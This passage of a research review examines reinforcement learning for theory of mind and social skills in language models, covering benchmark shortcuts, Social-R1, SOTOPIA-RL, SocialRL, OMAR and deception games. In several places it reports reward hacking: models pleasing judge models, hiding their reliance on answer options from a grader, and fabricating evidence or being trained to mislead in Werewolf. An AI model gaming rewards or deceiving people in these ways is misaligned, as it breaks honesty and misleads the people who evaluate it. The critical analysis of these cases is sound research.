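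Suppose the model writes eight responses about Sally and two are right. Right responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right responses have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.6. The algorithm changes the weights to make the two right responses more likely and the others less likely. If all eight were right, or all wrong, the scores would be the same and the model would learn nothing from them, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

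A model gets no more reward for working out what Sally saw than for picking the first container in the story, so training can strengthen either approach.

### High scores that did not carry over

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on three sets of questions. HiToM has stories built from templates with up to four layers of belief, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult for models. The researchers trained one copy on each set, one on each pair and one on all three, using 900 questions from each set. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and the correct format earned 0.1.

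For testing, they held back a fourth set, OpenToM, which has longer stories about people moving objects. They also held back FANToM questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows some fact. These are the results for five of the eight versions:

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (unseen) | FANToM lists (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but told to reason step by step | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
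| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Much of the rise on FANToM from 27% to 91.5% could come from the model dropping one assumption rather than from a large improvement in understanding. The false-belief questions offered two options, so guessing would give about 50%. The untrained model was evidently choosing the wrong option most of the time, perhaps because it assumed that everyone knew what the reader knew.

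On OpenToM, the seven trained copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With 600 questions, a score can easily move by two points by chance, so there is no sign of improvement. Changing only the question format also removed the gain. The copy trained on FANToM did slightly worse than the untrained model at listing who knew a fact, although those questions use the same kind of conversation.

### Why harder questions became easier

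HiToM can also show what a model has learned, because its questions have different numbers of belief layers. Sarangi and Salam trained further copies on particular layers:

| Trained on | One layer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| One layer | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Four layers | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| One, two and three layers | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

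Each extra layer should make a question harder, and for the untrained model it mostly did. The trend reversed for the copy trained on one to three layers, which scored best on four-layer questions even though it hadn't been trained on them. The copy trained only on four layers got much worse at one-layer questions. Anyone who can answer a four-layer question, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks, should also be able to work out what Ann thinks. The trained models had therefore probably learned a pattern in the stories that predicts the answer better when there are more layers.

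Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for answering each set of questions, turned the rules into code and tested them. One rule for HiToM is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character (Ann, in the example above) left the room. This rule ignores everyone else's beliefs but gets 95% of the questions right, and 99% of those with three or four layers. Sarangi and Salam's model can't have followed exactly this rule, because it would then have scored higher on one-layer questions, but it may have learned something similar.

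Four of the eight question sets that Zhong and colleagues examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. In ExploreToM, answering with the only room mentioned, or else the last container, is right 87% of the time. Sarangi and Salam had tried to avoid such shortcuts by choosing mostly ExploreToM questions that simple tracking could not solve, but some may have remained.

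An earlier success may also have come from shortcuts. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on HiToM-style and ExploreToM questions. Their smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from 24% to 86% on four-layer questions without training on any. But the smaller models' reasoning almost disappeared. The 1.5-billion-weight model wrote 88% less while its HiToM score doubled. Fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which suggests that the questions did not require much reasoning.

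The larger models kept reasoning, and their reasoning contained useful information. When Lu and colleagues removed the final sentence from one 7-billion-weight model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o mini did better on four-layer questions. So reinforcement learning can produce real belief tracking in a larger model, at least for stories of this kind.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

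Social-R1, the training method that Wu and colleagues built alongside ToMBench-Hard, tries to block shortcuts in two ways. The training questions resist simple rules, and the model also earns rewards for how it reasons. The researchers used 700 of the 800 questions to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion weights, and kept 100 for testing. There are five rewards:

| Reward | What earns it | What calculates it |
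|---|---|---|
| Answer | The right option | A program |
| Structure | Noticing cues, interpreting them, identifying goals and choosing a response, in that order | GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 |
| Content | Reasoning that fits the story and reads the characters correctly | A small model trained on 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning |
| Length | Little repetition and a moderate length | A formula |
| Format | Reasoning and answer in separate marked parts | A program |

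The combined reward is

total = format × [wₐ × answer + τ × (wₛ × structure + w꜀ × content)] × length

The weight wₐ is 2, while wₛ and w꜀ start at 1 and increase during training so that reasoning counts for more later on. The length reward is itself a product. One factor falls when the response is much shorter than 400 or longer than 2,500, probably measured in tokens. The other penalises repeated phrases:

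repetition factor = exp(−8 × (repetition rate − 0.1)), or 1 if the rate is 0.1 or less

For a repetition rate of 0.2, the factor is exp(−0.8) = 0.45. The formula multiplies the whole reward by this factor, so a response that repeats itself this much loses more than half of its reward even if the answer is right.

The weight τ determines how much the reasoning counts. The paper also uses τ for the repetition limit, which is 0.1, and gives no separate value for the weight. Early in training, a right answer with worthless reasoning earns 2, and a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns 2τ. At that stage, perfect reasoning is worth a tenth as much as a right answer if τ is 0.1, and just as much if τ is 1.

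The content reward also depends on the answer key being correct. To create examples of good reasoning, o3 received the answer from the answer key and wrote an explanation leading to it. GPT-5 then scored other responses against that explanation. The resulting reward model agreed with human experts about which reasoning was better in 87.5% of 200 pairs. But when the answer key is wrong, o3 has to justify a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to favour that justification.

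The answer key for the question about Isabella's trip, for example, makes little sense, but the trained 8B model still gives the key's answer, the museum tour. Its reasoning is that Isabella wants a compromise with her mother and that a museum would even let her pursue eco-tourism. The model seems to have learned to predict what the test's writers expect and to produce reasons for it.

### What Social-R1 improved

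Wu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of questions that they had not used for training:

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 75% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| SimpleToM (using what a character knows) | 54% | 93% | 62% | 97% |
| EmoBench (feelings and responses) | 53% | 68% | 59% | 70% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84% | 85% | 69% | 88% |
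| HiToM (layers of belief) | 56% | 66% | 55% | 71% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Average | 61% | 73% | 61% | 76% |

These gains are much larger than any Sarangi and Salam found on OpenToM, but they are uneven. SimpleToM accounts for about half of the 4B model's average gain and two-fifths of the 8B model's. Before training, Qwen3-4B blamed characters for not knowing what only the reader knew. Training raised its accuracy at judging their behaviour from 22% to 100%, but its accuracy on the simpler question of what the character knew fell from 90% to 86%.

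If a model based its judgements on what characters know, it should not get better at judging their behaviour while getting worse at recognising what they know. When the characters are always unaware of the problem, like Tom with the sour milk, a model can score 100% by always calling their behaviour reasonable. Testing it on stories in which the character knows the milk is sour would show whether it has replaced one fixed assumption with another.

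The 8B model improved so much on MotiveBench partly because it started with a low score. Before training, it scored 69% with its reasoning mode on and 79% with it off, while the smaller model scored 84%. Training may have stopped the reasoning mode from lowering its score. If we compare the trained 8B model with the better untrained mode on each test, its average gain is 11 points rather than 14, which is still substantial.

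HiToM is better evidence of transfer. It has shortcuts, but Social-R1's training did not include HiToM stories, so the models could not have learned the shortcuts by practicing on them. The 8B model remained weak at detecting white lies. Its score on the TactfulToM questions that test this rose only from 34% to 39%, although white lies are one of the question types in ToMBench-Hard.

### Which rewards mattered

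The researchers also trained versions without some of the rewards. These are the averages of the published scores on the six unseen tests:

| Rewards | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| No rewards for reasoning or length | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| All except length | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| All except structure | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| All except content | 68.8% | 72.7% |
| All five | 72.7% | 75.6% |

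For the 8B model, rewarding right answers alone produced 12 of the 14 points gained. Adding any two of the three reasoning and length rewards didn't improve on that, and adding all three gained two more points. The paper gives one score for each version, so a difference this small could come from ordinary variation between training runs. The extra rewards seem to matter more for the 4B model, where they account for almost five of the 11 points gained.

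The length reward had a clearer effect on HiToM. Without it, the 8B model's reasoning became about 3.5 times as long and its score fell from 71% to 63%, while the 4B model's score fell by less than two points. The 8B result fits the earlier finding that long reasoning can lower scores on questions about nested beliefs.

Some of the ablation scores contain errors. The paper reports that the 4B model trained without the content reward scored 44% on the 100 held-back ToMBench-Hard questions, but its category scores average 61%. The 44% was probably copied by mistake from the row above, which has the same overall score. If the category scores are right, this model did better than the one trained with all five rewards, which scored 48%.

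The 100-question test is also small and unevenly divided. The overall score gives six categories equal weight, even though one has 39 questions and another only seven. In total, the 8B model answered 42 questions correctly before training, 56 after training without reasoning or length rewards, and 68 after training with all five rewards. Training clearly helped on these questions, but the 12-question difference between the trained versions is less certain. More than half of the total gain came from questions about intentions. The same people wrote these questions and the training questions, so the model may have learned how those people think about intentions.

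All eight tests that Wu and colleagues used are multiple-choice, including the two similar to the training material. A model can improve on all of them by getting better at comparing options or by reliably finishing with one answer. The researchers argue that Social-R1 relies less on the options because its reasoning rarely mentions them before the end. But they had instructed GPT-4o to lower the structure reward for early mentions, so the model may have learned not to mention the options while still using them.

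### Why the two studies disagree

The variety of ToMBench-Hard's questions is a better explanation than their difficulty. The benchmark covers 32 kinds of question, from mixed emotions to pretend play, so no simple rule can answer most of them. Difficulty was similar for the two models before training. Qwen3-8B scored about 40% on the held-back ToMBench-Hard questions, while Sarangi and Salam's model scored 27%, 44% and 57.5% on its three sets.

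Rewarding the reasoning can't be the main reason either, because Social-R1's models improved on unseen tests without it. The base model may have helped, since Qwen3 is newer and its developers had already trained it to reason. But Qwen2.5-7B, the model Sarangi and Salam used, showed some transfer when Zhong and colleagues trained it on OpenToM, in which their search had found no shortcuts. The model's score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. Fine-tuning on the answers alone lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%.

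This is good evidence that the training questions matter, though the transfer is modest. The larger gain was on ExploreToM, one of the sets with shortcuts, so it may not reflect better belief tracking. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on ExploreToM instead, it scored about 95% on that set, but its HiToM score fell from 44% to about 35%.

The choice of tests also affects the conclusion. The Social-R1 paper did not use OpenToM, and Sarangi and Salam did not use SimpleToM or EmoBench. Someone who had tested Social-R1 only on SocialIQA and TactfulToM might have concluded that its training barely transfers.

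In *TimeHC-RL*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on ToMi (simple stories about moved objects), HiToM and ExploreToM, and added everyday situations from ToMBench and SocialIQA. The model could answer at once, analyse the situation briefly first, or reason at length. Its average score rose from 51% to 80% on the kinds of question it had trained on, and from 55% to 65% on unseen tests. On OpenToM's location questions, which were among the unseen tests, it rose from 61% to 70%. Broader training material may therefore help on OpenToM, where Sarangi and Salam saw no improvement.

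The unseen tests were very small, however. There were only 50 ToMATO questions and, judging by the published percentages, the model answered five more of them correctly. The largest improvement was again on SimpleToM, where the model's score for predicting behaviour rose from 17% to 35%.

TimeHC-RL also has a reward meant to make the model pay attention to the order of events. The researchers present each story in order and with its events shuffled, and a right answer to the ordered version earns a bonus of 0.4 if

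share right when ordered > 0.9 × share right when shuffled

A model that gets six of eight answers right both ways meets this condition, because 0.75 is more than 0.675. It can therefore earn the bonus without using the order. Adding the bonus raised the average on unseen tests by about three points, which could be chance on tests this small.

One of the paper's examples shows why a right answer isn't enough. The question involves four layers of belief about where some peas are. The model reasons that the peas are in the blue bathtub because nobody moved them again, which ignores the characters' beliefs. It then gives the correct answer, "green basket", which doesn't follow from its written reasoning.

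### Training on invented therapy sessions

Questions about feelings can also have set answers, but someone has to write them. For *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, published in January 2026, language models did this work. One played a therapy client, another played the therapist, and a third checked the quality of some of the conversations. A model then turned the conversations into 3,013 multiple-choice questions with explanations, in the same categories as EmoBench. The researchers fine-tuned four models on these questions and tested them on EmoBench:

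| Model | Understanding feelings, before | After | Choosing a response, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 21.5% | 13% | 60.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 19% | 18% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 68% | 68.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different results for Mistral after training, 20.5% and 60%. By either set of figures, of the four models, only the two with the lowest starting scores improved greatly.

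The questions have four options, so Llama's 13% for choosing a response is well below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give usable answers, and the researchers report that fine-tuning made the output format more reliable. Even after training, Mistral and Llama chose responses less accurately than Qwen did before training. The results therefore fit the idea that fine-tuning taught Mistral and Llama how to take the test. It may also have taught them something about feelings, but the lack of improvement in Gemma and Qwen makes that less likely.

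### How to tell a general skill from familiarity with tests

An experiment to separate the effect of social content from the effect of practice would need a control group that gets the same practice without the social content. Researchers could train one copy of a model on varied social questions and another on questions about outdated photographs, maps and labels. Both sets of questions would have the same layout, length and number of options, and should be equally difficult for the untrained model. If both copies improved equally on new social tests, the social content would not explain the improvement.

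In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that the parts of Qwen2.5-14B that detect a mismatch between a character's belief and reality also detect one between an old photograph and reality. Training a model on questions about old photographs might therefore improve its false-belief scores without teaching it anything about people. The tests should also include questions that this training can't teach a model to answer, such as why Ruth hides her dislike of the scarf.

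As in a strict test of a lie classifier, researchers should leave some kinds of question, such as those about white lies and hints, out of the training and write new test questions of those kinds afterwards. Half of the new questions should ask the model to answer in its own words.

The most useful questions would come in pairs that differ in one important detail, and a model would get credit only for answering both correctly. For example, Ruth could say the same words to Tom in both versions but dislike the scarf in one and love it in the other. Zhong and colleagues did something similar by having GPT-5 change a detail in each story so that the right answer changed. The model trained by reinforcement learning got 89% of the original OpenToM questions right and 81% of the changed ones, so it must have answered both versions correctly in at least 70% of pairs. For the model fine-tuned on answers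 alone, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 49%.

The experiment would need far more than 100 questions, since a score on 100 can easily be five points too high or too low by chance. With 1,000, the typical error is under two points. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times. If the copy trained on social questions answered unfamiliar kinds of question in its own words and beat the control copy on both halves of the pairs, familiarity with tests would be an unlikely explanation.

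## Training models through whole conversations

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer about where Sally will look for her marble, but a conversation succeeds or fails as a whole. If a seller gets a good price for a phone after ten remarks, a well-timed concession may have made the sale, or the buyer may have been ready to buy anyway. Working out which remarks training should encourage is called the credit assignment problem. A correct proof usually needs correct steps, but a negotiator can get a good price despite a blunder, or by lying.

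### Scoring each remark with hindsight

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o read finished SOTOPIA role-plays and rate how much each remark contributed to the result:

reward = goal score for the whole conversation × contribution of the remark (0 to 1)

Suppose Zane scores 8 out of 10 for his goal. Early on he mocked one of Giselle's offers, and later he offered her $20 off if she paid that day. If GPT-4o rates the mockery 0 and the concession 1, the mockery gets a reward of 0 and the concession gets 8. A simpler scheme gives every remark the full 8, so training encourages the mockery as much as the concession.

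The researchers trained a model with each of these schemes and two others. The rewards in this table are for the invented example, and the last column has the real goal scores on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios:

| Scheme | Mockery earns | Concession earns | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every remark gets the full score | 8 | 8 | 5.61 |
| One chosen remark gets it all | 0 | 8 | 6.64 |
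| Remarks share it, and this one gets half | 0 | 4 | 6.74 |
| Each remark is rated separately | 0 | 8 | 7.21 |

A model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76, so the first scheme was worse than no reinforcement learning. Even the best scheme doesn't fully separate skill from luck. If Giselle had walked out for some other reason and Zane's goal score had been 1, the same concession could have earned at most 1.

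GPT-4o bases its ratings partly on what happens later in the conversation, but a model in training needs a score before the conversation has finished. Yu and colleagues therefore trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the ratings from the conversation so far. They trained another copy to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then had it write several possible replies at each point and learn from the first copy's scores. The final goal score was 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o made its original ratings without considering what came later.

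The model that scored 7.81 was trained on the average of three rewards, for progress towards the goal, the relationship, and gaining knowledge. Oddly, rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score to 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal. Friendly remarks may help characters get what they want, or GPT-4o may give higher goal scores to friendly conversations.

### Rewards that reach back across turns

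*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model after it has played out a whole conversation, whereas Sotopia-RL trains on one reply at a time. A reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as advancing the goal, responding to the other person's feelings and staying in character. A remark's score for each quality is the share of criteria it passes. Rapport counts for more early on, and the goal for more in the middle.

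reward for a remark = 0.3 × weighted score, plus the result of the conversation if it is the last remark

In the earlier example, Zane's concession pleases Giselle but lowers the price, so its weighted score might be 0.5, giving a reward of 0.15. If his next and last remark scores 0.8 and the result is also 0.8, the reward for that remark is 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04. If later rewards aren't discounted, the total from the concession onwards is 0.15 + 1.04 = 1.19.

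A second network, the value network, predicts this total before each remark. If it predicted 0.90, the conversation went 0.29 better than expected, and training makes such a concession more likely. The full method also uses the network's later predictions. SocialRL bases most of the credit for the concession on what happened afterwards, whereas Sotopia-RL bases it on GPT-4o's judgment that the concession helped.

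The researchers trained four models and tested them with four conversation partners, including GPT-5.5. The table shows how often a model judge found that the models had achieved their goals in 259 new scenarios from SOTOPIA-π and in AgentSense, whose scenarios come from film and television scripts.

| Model | SOTOPIA-π, before | After | AgentSense, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 52% | 58% | 67% |
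| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 55% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 52% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, not trained this way | 69% | – | 92% | – |

Much of the paper's headline gain of 9.2 points, an average over four benchmarks, comes from Gemma. Without Gemma, the average gain is 7.0 points on SOTOPIA-π and 5.6 on AgentSense. In some cases, the conversation partner also matters more than the training. The trained Llama model achieved its goal in 50% of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B but 70% with GPT-5.5.

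Wang and colleagues also retested Sotopia-RL on SOTOPIA-π, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 42% to 49% but lowered its relationship score from 0.31 to 0.26. SocialRL raised both. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Sotopia-RL had improved relationships compared with imitation alone. The two teams used different scenarios and scoring, so the benefit to relationships may depend on how it is tested.

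The value network itself seems to help. With the same rewards and GPT-5.5 as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was 9.9 points higher with the value network than with GRPO, which compares each conversation with a group average. That average is a poor standard because one conversation may be friendly at the fifth turn while another is close to breaking down.

### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced OMAR, a training method in which a single model plays all the participants in a conversation and learns from each of them. GPT-5 scores every participant at the end. Spreading one final score over thousands of words makes training unstable, so OMAR first divides the credit between turns, then between the words within each turn.

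Two negotiators often have opposing goals, so their average score can't keep rising as both improve. For this reason, the researchers had their trained Qwen2.5-7B hold 100 conversations with the original version. The trained model did better than a Sotopia-RL model in the same test, both on SOTOPIA's criteria and on new ones such as empathy and seeking compromise. But GPT-5 both supplied the rewards and judged the test, so the model may partly have learned GPT-5's preferences.

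In one example, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily. The model, playing Alex, suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as a useful social skill called strategic commitment. But the conversation ends before tomorrow, so training rewards the promise without any test of whether Alex keeps it.

### Planning before speaking

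*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) splits each turn into two stages. The model first analyses the situation and writes a strategy, such as offering a small discount for immediate payment, and then writes a reply based on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores the strategy on its likely results and completeness. The strategy also gets credit for the progress made by a reply that follows it.

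To reward the replies, Claude estimates how close the speaker is to the goal, from 0 to 10, before and after each one. A gain counts as a share of the points still available, and a loss as a share of the points already held:

goal reward = (1 + share gained or lost) / 2

If Zane's concession moves him from 4 to 7, he gains half of the six points available, and the reward is 0.75. If it moves him from 4 to 2, he loses half of his four points, and the reward is 0.25.

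The model writes several replies at each turn. If Claude's estimates for them vary a lot, the replies earn the goal reward. If the estimates are nearly the same, the differences may only be noise, so the replies earn a reward for following the strategy instead. Either reward is lower for a reply that repeats the speaker's previous one.

These are the goal scores on SOTOPIA, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge:

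| Model | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| AMPO, which chooses how long to reason | 8.60 | 7.50 |
| Two stages, imitation only | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Two stages, rewarded only for the goal | 8.56 | 7.23 |
| Two stages, full method | 8.78 | 7.65 |

All the trained models in this section started from Qwen2.5-7B. Imitating expert conversations produced about two-thirds of the two-stage method's gain on the hard scenarios, and the new rewards added only 0.4 points over a simple goal reward. A model this small did well to beat GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is old, and GPT-5.5 beat every model trained with SocialRL.

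### Learning to please the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn whatever that judge likes. People had only a limited part in checking these four methods:

| Method | Source of the training scores | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL | GPT-4o | Rated finished conversations |
| SocialRL | A reward model | Checked the automatic scores of 100 conversations |
| OMAR | GPT-5 | No part in the main tests |
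| Two-stage method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three linguistics students compared strategies and replies in 50 situations |

The human ratings of Sotopia-RL are the most revealing:

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Sotopia-RL, rewarded only for the goal | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

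The goal reward improved the score by almost 0.4 points, whether GPT-4o or people did the rating. Adding the two extra rewards raised GPT-4o's ratings by another 0.6 points, but human ratings by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the model didn't learn to exploit the judge, because its gains held up with five different model judges and five partners. But model judges can share preferences that people don't have, and the human ratings suggest that most of the gain from the extra rewards reflected such preferences.

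SocialRL's automatic scores agree closely with people's, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, but one of its showcase conversations raises doubts about the goal score. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling their friendship. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit and Ethan agrees. The judge gives Ethan 0 for his goal because the idea wasn't his. When the trained model plays Ethan, he suggests a timer, they settle on ninety seconds, and he scores 1. If all Ethan wants is a faster game, the first conversation serves him at least as well. The training rewards taking the initiative, which can help in a negotiation but doesn't necessarily get you what you want.

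Models in OMAR also used cruder exploits, such as repeating their instructions or mixing languages, and still earned a reward when the conversation ended well. The problem is worse in Werewolf, because one side always wins, however badly everyone plays. Jiang and colleagues found that training failed unless they used GPT-5 to withhold credit from such turns, started from good examples and stopped training when problems became severe.

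In all of these checks, people judged conversations between models. A real buyer might find a trained negotiator pushy, or notice that its promises were empty. In the original SOTOPIA experiment, people played against GPT-4, and repeating that test with the newly trained models would show whether the training helps with human partners.

### Comparing interpretations without an answer key

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compares which interpretation has more evidence behind it instead of asking a judge for a score. The method trains models on single questions rather than whole conversations, but it addresses the same lack of an answer key.

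The model first gives several answers to a question, such as whether "Nice job" is praise or sarcasm. A frozen copy of the model then writes tests that would favour one answer over the other, for example whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen copy checks each test against the recording or text, and each answer gets a score:

score = share of tests for the answer that pass − share of tests against it that pass

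If two of three tests for sarcasm pass and one of three for praise passes, sarcasm scores 0.33 and praise scores −0.33, so responses that say "sarcasm" earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The model writes new tests as its answers change.

Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested it on new items from four collections. The table compares it with the best of seven other methods that don't use correct answers for rewards:

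| Test | What the model must judge | Before | Best other method | Comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | Whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY | Whether a remark is meant to be funny | 63.1 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| IntentQA | Why someone in a video does something | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| PrefEval | What suits a user's preferences | 44.7 | 56.5 | 75.4 |

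The small lead on IntentQA could be chance. The large gain on PrefEval may be weaker evidence of skill at reading people, because users often state their preferences earlier in the text. That gain also depended on writing new tests during training. The PrefEval score was 77.8 with new tests, compared with only 46.6 in the matching run with a fixed set.

The rewards were often wrong, but the model still improved. With 12 tests per question, the method picked the right answer 69% of the time on MOSEI and 66% on UR-FUNNY. However, the method can only use evidence that the model recognises. If Ruth hides her disappointment well, the tests may indicate that she is delighted, and training will reward that wrong answer.

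### Training on games of deception

In games with hidden roles, a model's guesses can be checked because the program records who the impostor is. These games also show that a model can win more often while getting worse at detection.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on a version of Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players talk and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor.

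Training the crewmates with rewards for winning and completing tasks made them much more successful than the untrained model, but they learned to win without working out who was lying. Even when training started from a model that could identify impostors, the model soon lost that ability and became equally likely to vote for anyone.

The researchers fixed this with two additions. To improve listening, they had the crewmates repeatedly predict who the impostor was and trained them on the right answer. To improve speaking, they rewarded each message by the change in the total probability that crewmates gave to the true impostor. If three crewmates gave the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 after it, the speaker's reward was 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as with the original rewards, and most of this gain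 came from the listening training.

Crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the impostor, because the speaking reward depends on whether the others reach the right conclusion, regardless of whether the evidence is true. At one stage they also learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, because only the impostor did. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed.

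In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with rewarding only wins. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. They therefore trained models separately to name the hidden roles from a partial record of a game. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 46% to 65% in Werewolf and from 55% to 78% in Avalon, where a hidden evil team sabotages missions. At most two-thirds of the players in a standard Avalon game are good, so calling everyone good would score up to 67%. Three other models finished between 69% and 71%, barely above that.

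The gains in Werewolf were largest late in the game. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 for finding the werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The model had evidently learned to use votes, deaths and earlier claims. This is progress in detecting hidden opponents, but the figures come from the training runs and don't show that the model can tell whether a single statement is a lie.

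Rewarding only wins did work for one role in Avalon, the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side with secret knowledge. The trained Assassin said little during the game and focused on that guess. Winning is a useful training signal for this role because it depends directly on inferring another player's role.

Zhang and colleagues also trained whole teams with rewards for identifying roles and coordinating votes. In nine-player Werewolf, their team won 72–96% of games against nine models, so it hadn't just learned one opponent's habits. Ratings of complete games rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5. The researchers attribute all 89 ratings of each version to invited people, but their check for overlap between the evaluator and an opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, implies that this model gave 74 of them. That would leave at most 15 ratings of each version from people,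 which is weak human evidence for the improvement.

OMAR's Werewolf training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Its figures for recognising deception, 51% for surviving villagers and 34% for eliminated ones, compare two groups of villagers rather than the model before and after training. Survivors also see more of the game, which gives them more chances to catch a lie.

Other training directly teaches models to mislead people or other models. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a werewolf's secret ally for steering votes towards an innocent player, and five models improved by 2 to 29 percentage points. Such rewards can make a model better at lying instead of better at detecting lies, so developers who want better lie detection should use them carefully.

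### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used a game-playing program to detect lies told by people. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. Cicero, a program that Meta trained to play at a human level, can estimate how good a set of moves is for each player. The researchers used it to calculate three warning signs for an offer:

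| Sign | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bait | How much the target gains by accepting, if the other player keeps the promise |
| Switch | How much worse off the target is if the other player breaks the promise |
| Edge | How much the deceiver gains if the target accepts and the deceiver breaks the promise |

A classifier combined these numbers with the wording of the message. The test used 1,000 messages from games between people. The players marked their own lies as they played, so the labels are unusually good. When the classifier flagged a message as a lie, it was right 95% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly half of the messages when asked directly, although only 8% were lies.

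The 95% figure is precision, which doesn't count the lies a detector misses. A detector that flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19 would also have 95% precision but would miss 61 of the 80 lies. Still, the approach fits Levine's advice to compare what people say with the context. Cicero supplies a possible motive, which the words alone may not reveal. A program could do the same in other negotiations only if it could estimate what each side stood to gain.

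### Warmer replies and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training chatbots to be warmer, which developers may hope will help people in distress, has the serious drawback of making them less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the new replies.

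The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worse conditions. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed with what the user wrote:

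| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
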